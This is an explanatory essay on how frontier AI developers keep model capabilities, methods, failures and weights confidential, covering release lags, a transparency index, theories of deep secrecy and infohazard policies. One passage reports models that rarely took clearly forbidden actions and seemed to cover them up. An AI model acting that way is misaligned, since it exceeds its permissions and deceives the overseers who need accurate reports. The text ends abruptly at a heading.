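# Secrecy about AI capabilities: how developers keep them confidential and what outsiders can still learn

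## How frontier AI models are built and who learns about them

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the best known. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a web browser, and developers usually demonstrate it with results on a defined task or test. A developer can test its model before anyone outside the company has seen it, and in most cases it also decides how much of the results to share. Outsiders therefore know less than insiders. This knowledge gap matters to anyone who has to judge how dangerous the technology is or how fast it is advancing.

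*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) observes that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them. It predicts that a growing number will stay there, possibly for as long as they are in use.

### From training run to release

A language model consists of its weights, a file of billions of numbers, and the relatively ordinary software that runs them. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant. People or other models grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the weights toward the answers that score well.

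A developer's staff can know a good deal about a model before its pretraining ends. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error shortly after the training run began. OpenAI's staff fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. Here C is the amount of computing, L is the model's error in predicting text (OpenAI measured it on its own unpublished code), and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. The prediction was accurate. A similar extrapolation for short programming problems was nearly as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group, and OpenAI could not forecast some other abilities. The arithmetic is simple, but only people inside OpenAI had the small models needed to do it.

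Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a detailed public account of the later stages for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic pretrained Mythos Preview on web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, but has not disclosed the proportions. During training, its staff saved copies of the model at successive points, called snapshots, and tested several of them, along with a "helpful-only" version that had no safeguards. Anthropic also pays contract workers, through outside platforms, to compare its models' answers and try to provoke bad ones, so a few people outside the company see parts of the work.

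Early signs in training suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually strong. Worried that the model might damage internal systems, staff spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before letting colleagues use it widely, a precaution the company had not taken before. Staff began using it on February 24, 2026. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the public can ever use the model. At this point, knowledge of the model spreads from the project team to a much larger part of the workforce. Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

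Outside testers, including government organisations, then examined the model for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Inside the company, specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment about risk. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, 42 days after internal use began. It released the model only to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it did not make generally available, so until then a model kept inside the company would ordinarily have had none.

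Investors and rivals don't learn about a model at a fixed point in this sequence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that investors rely on the test results companies publish, much as journalists and the public do. A large investor can ask for more in private. Rivals can buy access once a model is on sale and test it like any other customer.

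Governments can learn much more about an AI system once it is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, pointed out that a product on the market produces evidence through user reports, academic tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. They argued that internal use produces none, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses. They contrasted this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies file trial plans before testing begins. "None" is probably too strong, since their own paper repeats a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing about 90% of the company's code. But Amodei chose to disclose that figure, which supports their point that companies decide what outsiders learn.

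Releasing a model does not give the public the same system that staff have. Kwon and Casper write that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. An internal system may read private code or start training runs, and its operators can keep modifying it without ever issuing a numbered version. Release can also happen in steps. Google has described testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outside testers, and then opening it to a small portion of users. Counting the product names on a price list is also a poor way to count the models a company has trained. For example, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in a later system card as two configurations of a single new model.

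### Four kinds of information

An outsider might want four different things from a developer, which can share any one of them and withhold the rest.

A developer can keep four kinds of information about a model secret. The first is what the model can do, which is the subject of most worries about hidden capabilities. The second is how the company made it, which covers the architecture (the model's internal design), the training data, the amount of computing and the training methods. A competitor would most like to copy this part. The third is what went wrong, including misbehaviour in testing, security incidents and mistakes in the evaluations. The fourth is the weights, the file that contains the model itself. A person who copies that file can run the model without the developer's filters and keep it whatever the developer does afterwards.

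Developers differ widely in how much of each they disclose. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published long accounts of capabilities and failures, little about method, and no weights. Developers of "open-weight" models do nearly the reverse by letting anyone download the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can test such a model as much as they like and still not know how to build it.

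The four are not completely separate. Anyone who has a model's weights can measure its capabilities, and Google has argued that figures for computing and model size, combined with a description of the architecture and data, could let others reconstruct its approach. Still, a reason to guard weights against theft is not necessarily a reason to withhold test scores, so anyone who defends secrecy should say which of the four they mean.

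Failures are the hardest of these for outsiders to discover on their own. Anthropic reported that its staff had found oversights late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview that had put the company at risk of underestimating the model. It also reported rare cases in which its models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to cover up those actions. A customer with full access to the finished model might discover this misbehavior, but testing the model would not reveal the oversights, because they were in Anthropic's procedures.

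### From routine publication to withheld detail

In the 2010s, companies routinely published their methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, in an open paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. OpenAI's papers on GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 described the models' architecture, data and training in considerable detail, as freeCodeCamp noted in a review of the series. Even then, companies that published their methods did not always release the weights. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but never released its weights.

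People usually date the change to the GPT-4 report of March 2023. The report describes the model's capabilities in detail, with results from dozens of exams and benchmarks. On a simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth. But in one sentence, OpenAI declined to give further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In the same report, it said it planned to show more to third parties who could advise it on weighing those considerations against the scientific value of openness.

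Other companies have moved the same way, if unevenly. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report like the one it published for Llama 2. Mistral, a French developer once known for open weights, did not release the weights of Medium 3. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), most of the notable 2025 models tracked by Stanford's AI Index came without training code, and the most common form of release was paid access through an interface that the developer controls.

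### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Anecdotes like these can mislead. The best attempt at a measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general model on which many products are built.) They score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and give one point for each disclosure that meets the standard. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including whether the developer tested for risks beforehand and published the results at release. The remaining 36 cover use after release, including whether the developer discloses misuse incidents.

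Two members of the team independently score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft score and can correct it or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
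| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on the 2025 edition, which was still the latest, and advised caution in interpreting the fall in AI companies' transparency from 58 to 40 points.

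Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies writing their own reports, which added new information on 16.6 indicators on average (last column of the table). The team also rewrote the questions for 2025: 55 indicators were new, 36 adapted older ones, and only nine stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of invited companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and that reports the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as high as the companies' own. Because of these changes, the 17-point fall in the average score does not mean that companies became more secretive by the same amount.

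Comparisons within single companies are better evidence. Of the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. Cases where a company was asked the same question twice are better evidence still. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Several companies did therefore withdraw facts they had once published, but nobody can reliably quantify the trend for the whole industry.

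The 2025 results also show which kinds of information companies disclose. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only two supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests, and none disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 points on resources. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells to businesses, stated how much computing the final training run used. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Five released their models' weights. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to incentives, since companies can use good capability scores to sell a product but may be sued over risks they publish.

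A company can score high without disclosing anything important about the frontier. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, and the developers whose models probably took the most computing reveal the least about how much they used. Every indicator counts the same, so disclosing water consumption adds as much to a score as disclosing a risk evaluation. A developer that lacks a piece of information can sometimes get the point by naming the supplier that has it. The scorers judge whether a statement meets the standard, but the procedure they describe doesn't include checking whether it is true.

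The Index's most serious limit for the study of hidden capabilities is that it doesn't assess unreleased models. It scores one flagship model per company, as of May 2025, and leaves out any developer that released no model that year. The closest it comes is an indicator for publishing a roadmap of upcoming models or products, which nine companies satisfied. A developer could earn all 100 points while using a far stronger model internally. Anthropic's 46 points in December 2025 were for Claude 4, and less than three months later its employees were using Mythos Preview.

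## What counts as a safety-relevant secret

For some weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's staff knew, but the public did not, that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Anthropic also kept secret the proportions of different kinds of text in the model's training data. Only the first secret would have given an outsider much reason to worry more about cyberattacks.

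A safety-relevant secret is a fact withheld from outsiders that would change a reasonable outsider's estimate of serious risk. Serious risk means the risk of large-scale harm, such as an attack on a power grid or the loss of human control over an AI system. The fact could raise or lower the estimate, so a developer also has a safety-relevant secret if it finds that its model is much worse at designing pathogens than people fear and doesn't tell anyone outside.

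A hidden fact matters to the extent that adding it to the public evidence would change the probability of harm. If a rival publishes a similar result, the fact may stop mattering even though it is still secret, because the public evidence now includes much of the same information. Nobody can calculate these probabilities precisely, and reasonable people disagree about how much a given test result should change them, so some cases will be borderline. A developer doesn't necessarily have to publish every fact that matters, since publishing some of them would do more harm than good.

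### Trade secrets, hazards and other neighbours

The legal test for a trade secret is commercial and does not depend on how dangerous the information is. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. A developer's recipe for training data easily qualifies. It is less clear that the record of a failed safety test does, though a lawyer could argue that rivals would save money by learning which approaches fail.

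A security secret is information that would help someone break in, steal or attack, such as the layout of the system that guards a model's weights. The concept overlaps heavily with that of an information hazard, which Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. It can also be a general idea. For example, once people know that a fission bomb is possible, a capable team may be able to work out the details. Even published facts can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because this narrows an attacker's search through many possible methods.

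Bostrom's category of "information hazards" is wider than most people who use the term in AI would expect. It includes the risk of a firm losing intellectual property to a competitor, and the risk of embarrassment. A company can therefore truthfully call almost any damaging fact an information hazard, so it matters who would be harmed. AI researchers usually shorten the term to "infohazard" and mean information that would help people build dangerous systems, or build powerful ones sooner.

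In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok distinguished secrecy, or intentional concealment, from privacy, or protection from unwanted access by other people. An employee's medical history is private even if no one tries to hide it. A customer's conversation with a chatbot is normally private too, but if the customer is using it to plan a poisoning, the company holds information that is both private and relevant to safety.

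A lie requires a statement that the speaker believes is false. A developer that refuses to discuss its next model is keeping a secret, but if it denies having a model it has already trained, it is lying to protect that secret.

A fact that nobody at the company has discovered isn't a secret. The oversights in Anthropic's testing of Mythos Preview became possible secrets only when staff noticed them, and Anthropic then published them. This leaves a loophole, because a developer that would rather not know a result can decline to run the test and so have no result to hide. But its decision not to test can itself be a secret.

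One discovery can fall under several of these headings. Suppose a model finds an unpatched flaw in a popular browser. The exact steps for exploiting it are a security secret and an information hazard. The prompts and software that led the model to the flaw may be a trade secret. The model's ability to find such flaws is a safety-relevant secret, and the developer can usually disclose it without revealing the steps.

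### Shallow and deep secrets

Some secrets are hidden so well that outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the term "deep secret" for these in a 1988 book about disputes between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her work, but not what was said, the secret is shallow, and she can decide whether to pursue it. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and vigilance can't help her when a secret is perfectly deep.

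The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, extended the idea to governments and replaced the two boxes with a continuum. A secret's position on it depends on four things:

- **How many people know that something is being hidden.** Each additional person is another possible leak and another source of clues.
- **What sorts of people know.** Pozen imagined a Central Intelligence Agency plot to kill a foreign prime minister. While only intelligence officers know, the secret is very deep. A handful of Justice Department lawyers would make it shallower and might stop the plot, because their job is to enforce the law.
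- **How much they know.** People may know that information exists, what it roughly concerns and how to go about finding it. Published rules about what officials may classify give the public some notice even when every classified document stays shut.
- **How soon they know.** Disclosure counts for most while outsiders can still influence the decision. If the public hears of the plot the day after the killing, Pozen would still call it a deep secret.

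This scheme fits a company with thousands of employees better than Scheppele's picture of one keeper and one target does. A dangerous result known only to a research team becomes a shallower secret when the company's lawyers, its board or an outside evaluator learn that it exists, even if the public hears nothing. A disclosure can also come in time for one decision but too late for another. For example, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview came before any general release, but too late for outsiders to influence the model's use inside the company.

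The comparison with government has limits. Pozen could argue that citizens have a claim to official information because the state acts in their name and with their taxes. The public doesn't elect AI companies, so its claim to their information has to rest on something else, most plausibly that people outside the company would bear much of the harm if a model proved dangerous.

Deep secrets are harder for outsiders to investigate. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) pointed out that people who file requests under the US Freedom of Information Act struggle to ask for records they do not know exist. The Act doesn't cover private companies, but a journalist or regulator questioning a developer has the same difficulty. Shallow secrets can still conceal illegal conduct, as Condon noted of government secrets in the *Washington University Law Review*.

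### Who has to justify a secret

Bok's earlier book about lying began from the presumption that lying is wrong. As Kirkus Reviews noted when *Secrets* appeared, she made no such presumption about secrecy, which can protect people as well as harm them, and she offered no single test for judging it. In her view, individuals should have some control over what others learn about their personal lives, so anyone who wants to pry must justify it. When secrecy is combined with power over other people, as it often is in governments and large firms, the keeper must justify the secrecy.

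A developer that conceals a dangerous capability has this kind of power, because the people exposed to the danger cannot object to it or prepare for it. Under Bok's argument, a developer that conceals its data recipe must meet a much lower standard.

A secret is harder to justify when outsiders don't know it exists. Scheppele thought such deep secrets presumptively unjust. Pozen was more cautious, but found that the good arguments for state secrecy seldom justify hiding a secret's existence. One of those arguments is that officials speak more frankly in private. Bostrom cites some evidence for this from a study of the US Federal Reserve, which found that members of its interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. But a committee can keep its discussions private while letting the public know that it is meeting.

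The best defence of deep secrecy draws on Bostrom's point that merely learning something is possible can set rivals or attackers to work on it. In such cases, admitting that the secret exists reveals part of it. Clumsy concealment can do the same, since an adversary who notices it may infer that what is hidden is valuable. These are real reasons, but they apply to particular discoveries, and Bostrom also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. A developer that relies on this defence should at least be willing to explain it to someone outside the company who can keep a confidence.

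### Hard cases

A black bar in a published report hides the words but lets readers see that something is missing, roughly how long it is, and what the surrounding text is about. This was the case when the nonprofit evaluator METR published a redacted report on Anthropic. Such a secret is shallow, but it may still be relevant to safety. If the editor deletes the passage without marking the cut, the same fact becomes a much deeper secret.

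A model that nobody outside has heard of is harder to classify. Anyone who follows the industry assumes that developers have unreleased models, so the existence of one surprises nobody. But almost any secret looks shallow if it is described vaguely enough, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to be developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have expected an atomic bomb. An unknown model that is slightly better than the one on sale may be a deep secret of little importance. If the model can do something that outsiders believe is years away, assuming that developers have unreleased models gives them no useful warning.

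Some contracts forbid signers from revealing that the contract exists, as OpenAI's exit agreements with departing staff once did. Such a contract can be a safety-relevant secret even though it contains no information about any model, because outsiders treat former employees' silence as weak evidence that nothing is badly wrong. Outsiders who learn that the employees had agreed to keep silent should give that evidence less weight.

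When a test result would help an attacker, the developer can often disclose the conclusion and withhold the method. To judge the risk, outsiders need to know that a model gives substantial help with making a nerve agent, but they don't need the successful prompts and chemical steps that an attacker would use. If even the conclusion would help attackers by telling them which model to try, the developer can first tell a government agency or an outside evaluator, which reduces the depth of the secret without publishing anything.

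Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are hardest to separate when the secret is a training method that would speed up rivals. Such a method is a trade secret and also what Bostrom calls a development hazard, because progress in a field can create dangerous abilities no matter who makes it. OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for withholding the details of GPT-4. Outsiders can revise their forecasts without knowing the method if they know roughly how much faster or cheaper training has become. But announcing the size of the gain might prompt competitors to look for the method, so a developer has some safety grounds for hiding that too. Those grounds coincide exactly with the developer's commercial interest, so outsiders have reason to discount them.

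### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default

Two organisations have tried to keep research secret for safety reasons and have published their rules. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that the institute would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

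Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance where basic research leads. Some ideas resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with guaranteed error bounds that makes computations safer but not faster. MIRI would want to spread those widely. Others might resemble probability theory, which cannot classify photographs by itself but helped researchers invent systems that can. Soares conceded that this worry matters less if powerful AI is close, because people would have little time to build on MIRI's ideas.

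Soares also said that researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole lines of thought that might turn out to be dangerous, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The evidence for this is the researchers' own impressions. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues first and judge its safety later. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas took time and that few outsiders had found MIRI's existing papers useful.

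The announcement was unusually frank about the drawbacks. MIRI expected more trouble recruiting, less scientific feedback and a harder time with donors, who would see less of what they were paying for. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the move the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. Critics later objected to secrecy between coworkers, and defenders replied that this is normal wherever people handle truly sensitive material.

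MIRI's secrets were fairly shallow in Pozen's terms, because outsiders knew that the institute was withholding research and could read why, though not what it had found. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirmed that the policy covered its research overall and reported that recruitment was going well, so one of the predicted problems, harder recruitment, was slow to appear. In late 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed, but outsiders could hardly check this because so little of the work was public. By 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and outreach, which Soares had specifically said in 2018 was not its aim.

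### Conjecture's information-hazard policy

Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2021 to work on alignment, published a more detailed set of rules in 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers information that could speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It explicitly excludes facts that would only hurt the company's reputation. The policy covers, for example, a faster way to train networks. It also covers the news that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a published technique, since that would draw attention to the technique.

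Staff assign each project one of three levels. Only people on a written list may know about a "secret" project, named groups may know about a "private" one, and anyone may know about a "public" one. The coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse, but every member of a secret project must agree before it becomes private. A strong majority of trusted outsiders must also agree before it is published. Anyone who deliberately leaks information, including an executive, will be fired.

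Conjecture justified the lists with a calculation. If each of n people independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, the chance that nobody leaks is pⁿ. For 30 people, that chance is 74% when p is 99%, 21% when p is 95%, and 4% when p is 90%. Colleagues probably don't act independently, but the calculation shows why Conjecture didn't want to rely on trusting everyone at the company.

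The policy asks staff to practise "meta-honesty", which means admitting, when someone asks directly, that they are observing a policy that hides things. But it also advises them that it is usually easier and safer to avoid implying that infohazards exist, and that people with no need to know would ideally not even know how many secret projects there are. An outsider who reads the policy knows that Conjecture has secrets, but has to ask the right question to learn that a conversation touches on one.

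Readers who welcomed the document also criticised it. One expected consulting outsiders to lengthen the process from days to months, and thought a chief executive who alone knew every secret would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another noted that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto. Others said the policy explained how to handle hazardous information but offered only a handful of examples of how to recognise it.

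In 2023, critics went further, arguing that the rules concentrated power in Leahy and that staff who could not see one another's projects might be unable to tell whether the company was adding to the danger. They also complained that Conjecture was withholding details of its new research plan under the policy, which made the plan hard to evaluate. This is a serious problem for an organisation whose purpose is safety, because outsiders cannot tell bad research from dangerous research when neither is published.

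Conjecture had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, but by then none had publicly committed to doing so. According to his Wikipedia article, Connor Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

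## The gap between what developers have and what the public knows

A developer's release lag is the time between when a model exists inside the company and when the public can use it. The lag doesn't reliably measure how much less outsiders know than insiders. That gap can be small despite a long lag if the company describes the model before releasing it, and it can be large even with no lag if the company discloses little about the model.

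Once a developer releases a model, the public no longer has to wait for access to it. Customers can measure what the model does, but they can't see what went wrong in training or how staff corrected it. OpenAI also never told buyers of GPT-4 how large the model was.

In April 2026, the public couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview but could read Anthropic's long account of its abilities and failures. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a data leak had revealed the model's existence on March 26. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's Logan Graham told Axios that the company needed to talk publicly about the model because others would release similar ones in six to 18 months.

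The public hears about other unreleased models only through rumours. In November 2023, journalists reported that an OpenAI project called Q* might be an advance in mathematical reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Between those dates, outsiders knew enough to ask about the project, but they had no test results and could not tell whether the reports were exaggerated.

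Outsiders can name examples of completely unknown models only after those models come to light. Anthropic revealed "Model 2", a model stronger than Mythos 5, in an August 2026 risk report, its own written assessment of the dangers its models pose. Its staff were already using the model heavily. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in July 2025. Many of the 52 were probably variants or old versions, so the count is better evidence of how many models a developer keeps than of how good they are.

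Some models belong in two of these groups. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A model's release lag can therefore be longer for breaking into computers than for writing essays.

### How long past lags lasted

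Public dates exist for only a few models, and they start from different events.

| Model | Earliest date known | Public learned what it could do | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | March 2023, after about 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023, first reports of Q* | September 2024 | September 2024, after about 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025, announcement of its result | July 2025 | OpenAI planned none for "several months" |
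| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, start of wide staff use | April 7, 2026 | None at first, only selected organisations |

The GPT-4 figure is the most reliable, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the date the model "finished training". This probably means pretraining, since staff kept testing and adjusting the model until its release. For much of that time, the public based its idea of the best available AI on ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 with a weaker model.

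The ten months for o1 are harder to interpret. The count begins with a press report about Q*, and the project must have been older than the report. But Q* may have been an early experiment rather than the model OpenAI eventually sold. If we could count from the end of o1's own training, as we can for GPT-4, the lag would probably be shorter.

Of the three OpenAI cases, the olympiad model had the smallest knowledge gap when its existence became public, because outsiders learned the headline result almost at once. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Public models were far behind. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI chatbots claim gold at International Math Olympiad* reported that when researchers gave the same problems to several of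 them, none scored above 13 points, and a bronze medal took 19. OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote on July 19 that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

Scientific American reported that a three-person team had started the project only a few months before the contest, so OpenAI can't have had the model for long by then. Its reason for not releasing the model right away may also have been innocent, since part of any release lag is the work of turning an experiment into a product. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model* reports that OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek later promised the improved version and said that public releases now have to be highly polished.

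Google reached gold-medal level at the same olympiad, but it planned to give a version of its model first to mathematicians and other trusted testers and then to paying subscribers, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. The research group Epoch AI later tested the public version and described its strengths and weaknesses in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

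Delaney and Acharya opened their essay with OpenAI's olympiad model. They argued that systems well ahead of the public ones increasingly stay inside companies, where policymakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers. The olympiad model is one such system, but it is poor evidence of a trend because OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for seven months three years earlier. Their argument about incentives is stronger. A company whose model can do useful research has little reason to sell competitors the same help, and Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own private data, that only its engineers could use.

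Delaney and Acharya also saw a use for the lag. If security firms can use a strong model before attackers can, they have time to find and fix flaws, a period the two called an "adaptation buffer". Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview about seven months later followed much the same plan. Such a buffer requires the developer to tell at least the defenders what it has. It also makes the model more attractive to steal, because thieves would otherwise have to wait months for the public version.

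### Redwood Research's crystal ball

Release lags don't measure how useful the missing information is. Buck and Anders (2026) tried to estimate this in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Buck, who drafted the post, imagined choosing between a job at a frontier developer, with all the private information that normally comes with it, and a crystal ball that reveals everything Buck would otherwise learn over the next n months. Buck estimated that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead.

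The number is an informed guess, as Buck acknowledged. He reported that the company staff he had asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody had done a proper survey. The number also applies to one unusually well-connected person, who hears industry rumours and talks to employees of frontier developers all the time, so someone who relies on newspapers would be further behind.

The estimate also doesn't describe what a company's leaders know. Developers limit some information to the staff who need it, and Buck thought a technical employee's knowledge was somewhat more than halfway from an outside researcher's to the chief executive's. Employees also learn little about rival companies, except through gossip.

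Buck and Anders compared three areas of knowledge and ranked safety work first and model capabilities, the subject of most public worry, second. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave well, which problems tend to appear, and how staff deal with them. For example, outsiders know very little about how frontier developers do "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how a company's managers would react to evidence that a model was misbehaving, although this isn't exactly a secret.

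Their main examples of insiders knowing more than the public about capabilities were GPT-4 and o1, but they thought this advantage had since become small. They noted that Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after deploying it internally (six weeks, according to the dates in Anthropic's system card). Insiders can also be wrong about their own products, and the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it.

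Buck and Anders ranked algorithms and architecture last. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing between a bigger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI was at first secretive about training models to reason step by step. Buck and Anders considered these cases exceptions, arguing that the best private models can't depend on many large secrets because models with public weights are not far behind them.

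Some commenters on Buck and Anders' post disputed this last argument. One had the impression that developers had kept many trade secrets out of public research, and that ideas move between the big companies much more easily than out of them. The same reader pointed out that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Another thought that open models are further behind than their test scores suggest, because their developers concentrate on coding and are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. A third comment, by contrast, was that employees who believe they have the secret to some ability may ignore outside research they ought to read.

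These objections matter more for forecasting how fast AI will improve than for Buck's question, which was what would help make AI safer. A trick that only makes training cheaper does little for safety but could matter a lot to a forecast, and for that purpose 2.5 months is probably too low.

### Competition and the expected reversal

In May 2026, Buck and Anders expected the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 for seven months because it was well ahead. Now that rivals are close behind, a company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a rival that releases first.

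They expected this to reverse if one company's AI sped up its own research enough to give it a secure lead. That company would feel less pressure to release anything, and the models its researchers used would get further ahead of the ones it sold. Outsiders would then have the least information when they needed it most. Buck and Anders added that outsiders may learn less than they used to even from quick releases, because developers increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents, and customers often can't see exactly what the model inside is doing.

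The short-term forecast soon gained some support. Buck and Anders had written that Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos. Less than three weeks later, on May 28, Anthropic said it would offer models with comparable cybersecurity abilities to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Anthropic credited better safeguards and didn't mention competition, though competition gave it more reason to hurry.

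Model 2 is weaker evidence of the reversal than it first appears. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, for longer tasks that it carried out on its own, and for generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. But Anthropic described it as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which the blogger Zvi thought was equal to several ordinary releases (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell.

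Anthropic did not have a secure lead either. In August it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By September 1, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra and said the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. That was about as soon as Graham had thought a rival might catch up.

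Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Such a delay lengthens the lag, but for a different reason from the one Buck and Anders had in mind. Their leader holds a model back because its lead allows it to, whereas OpenAI was holding back a product while competitors were selling theirs.

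### The November 2026 Axios report

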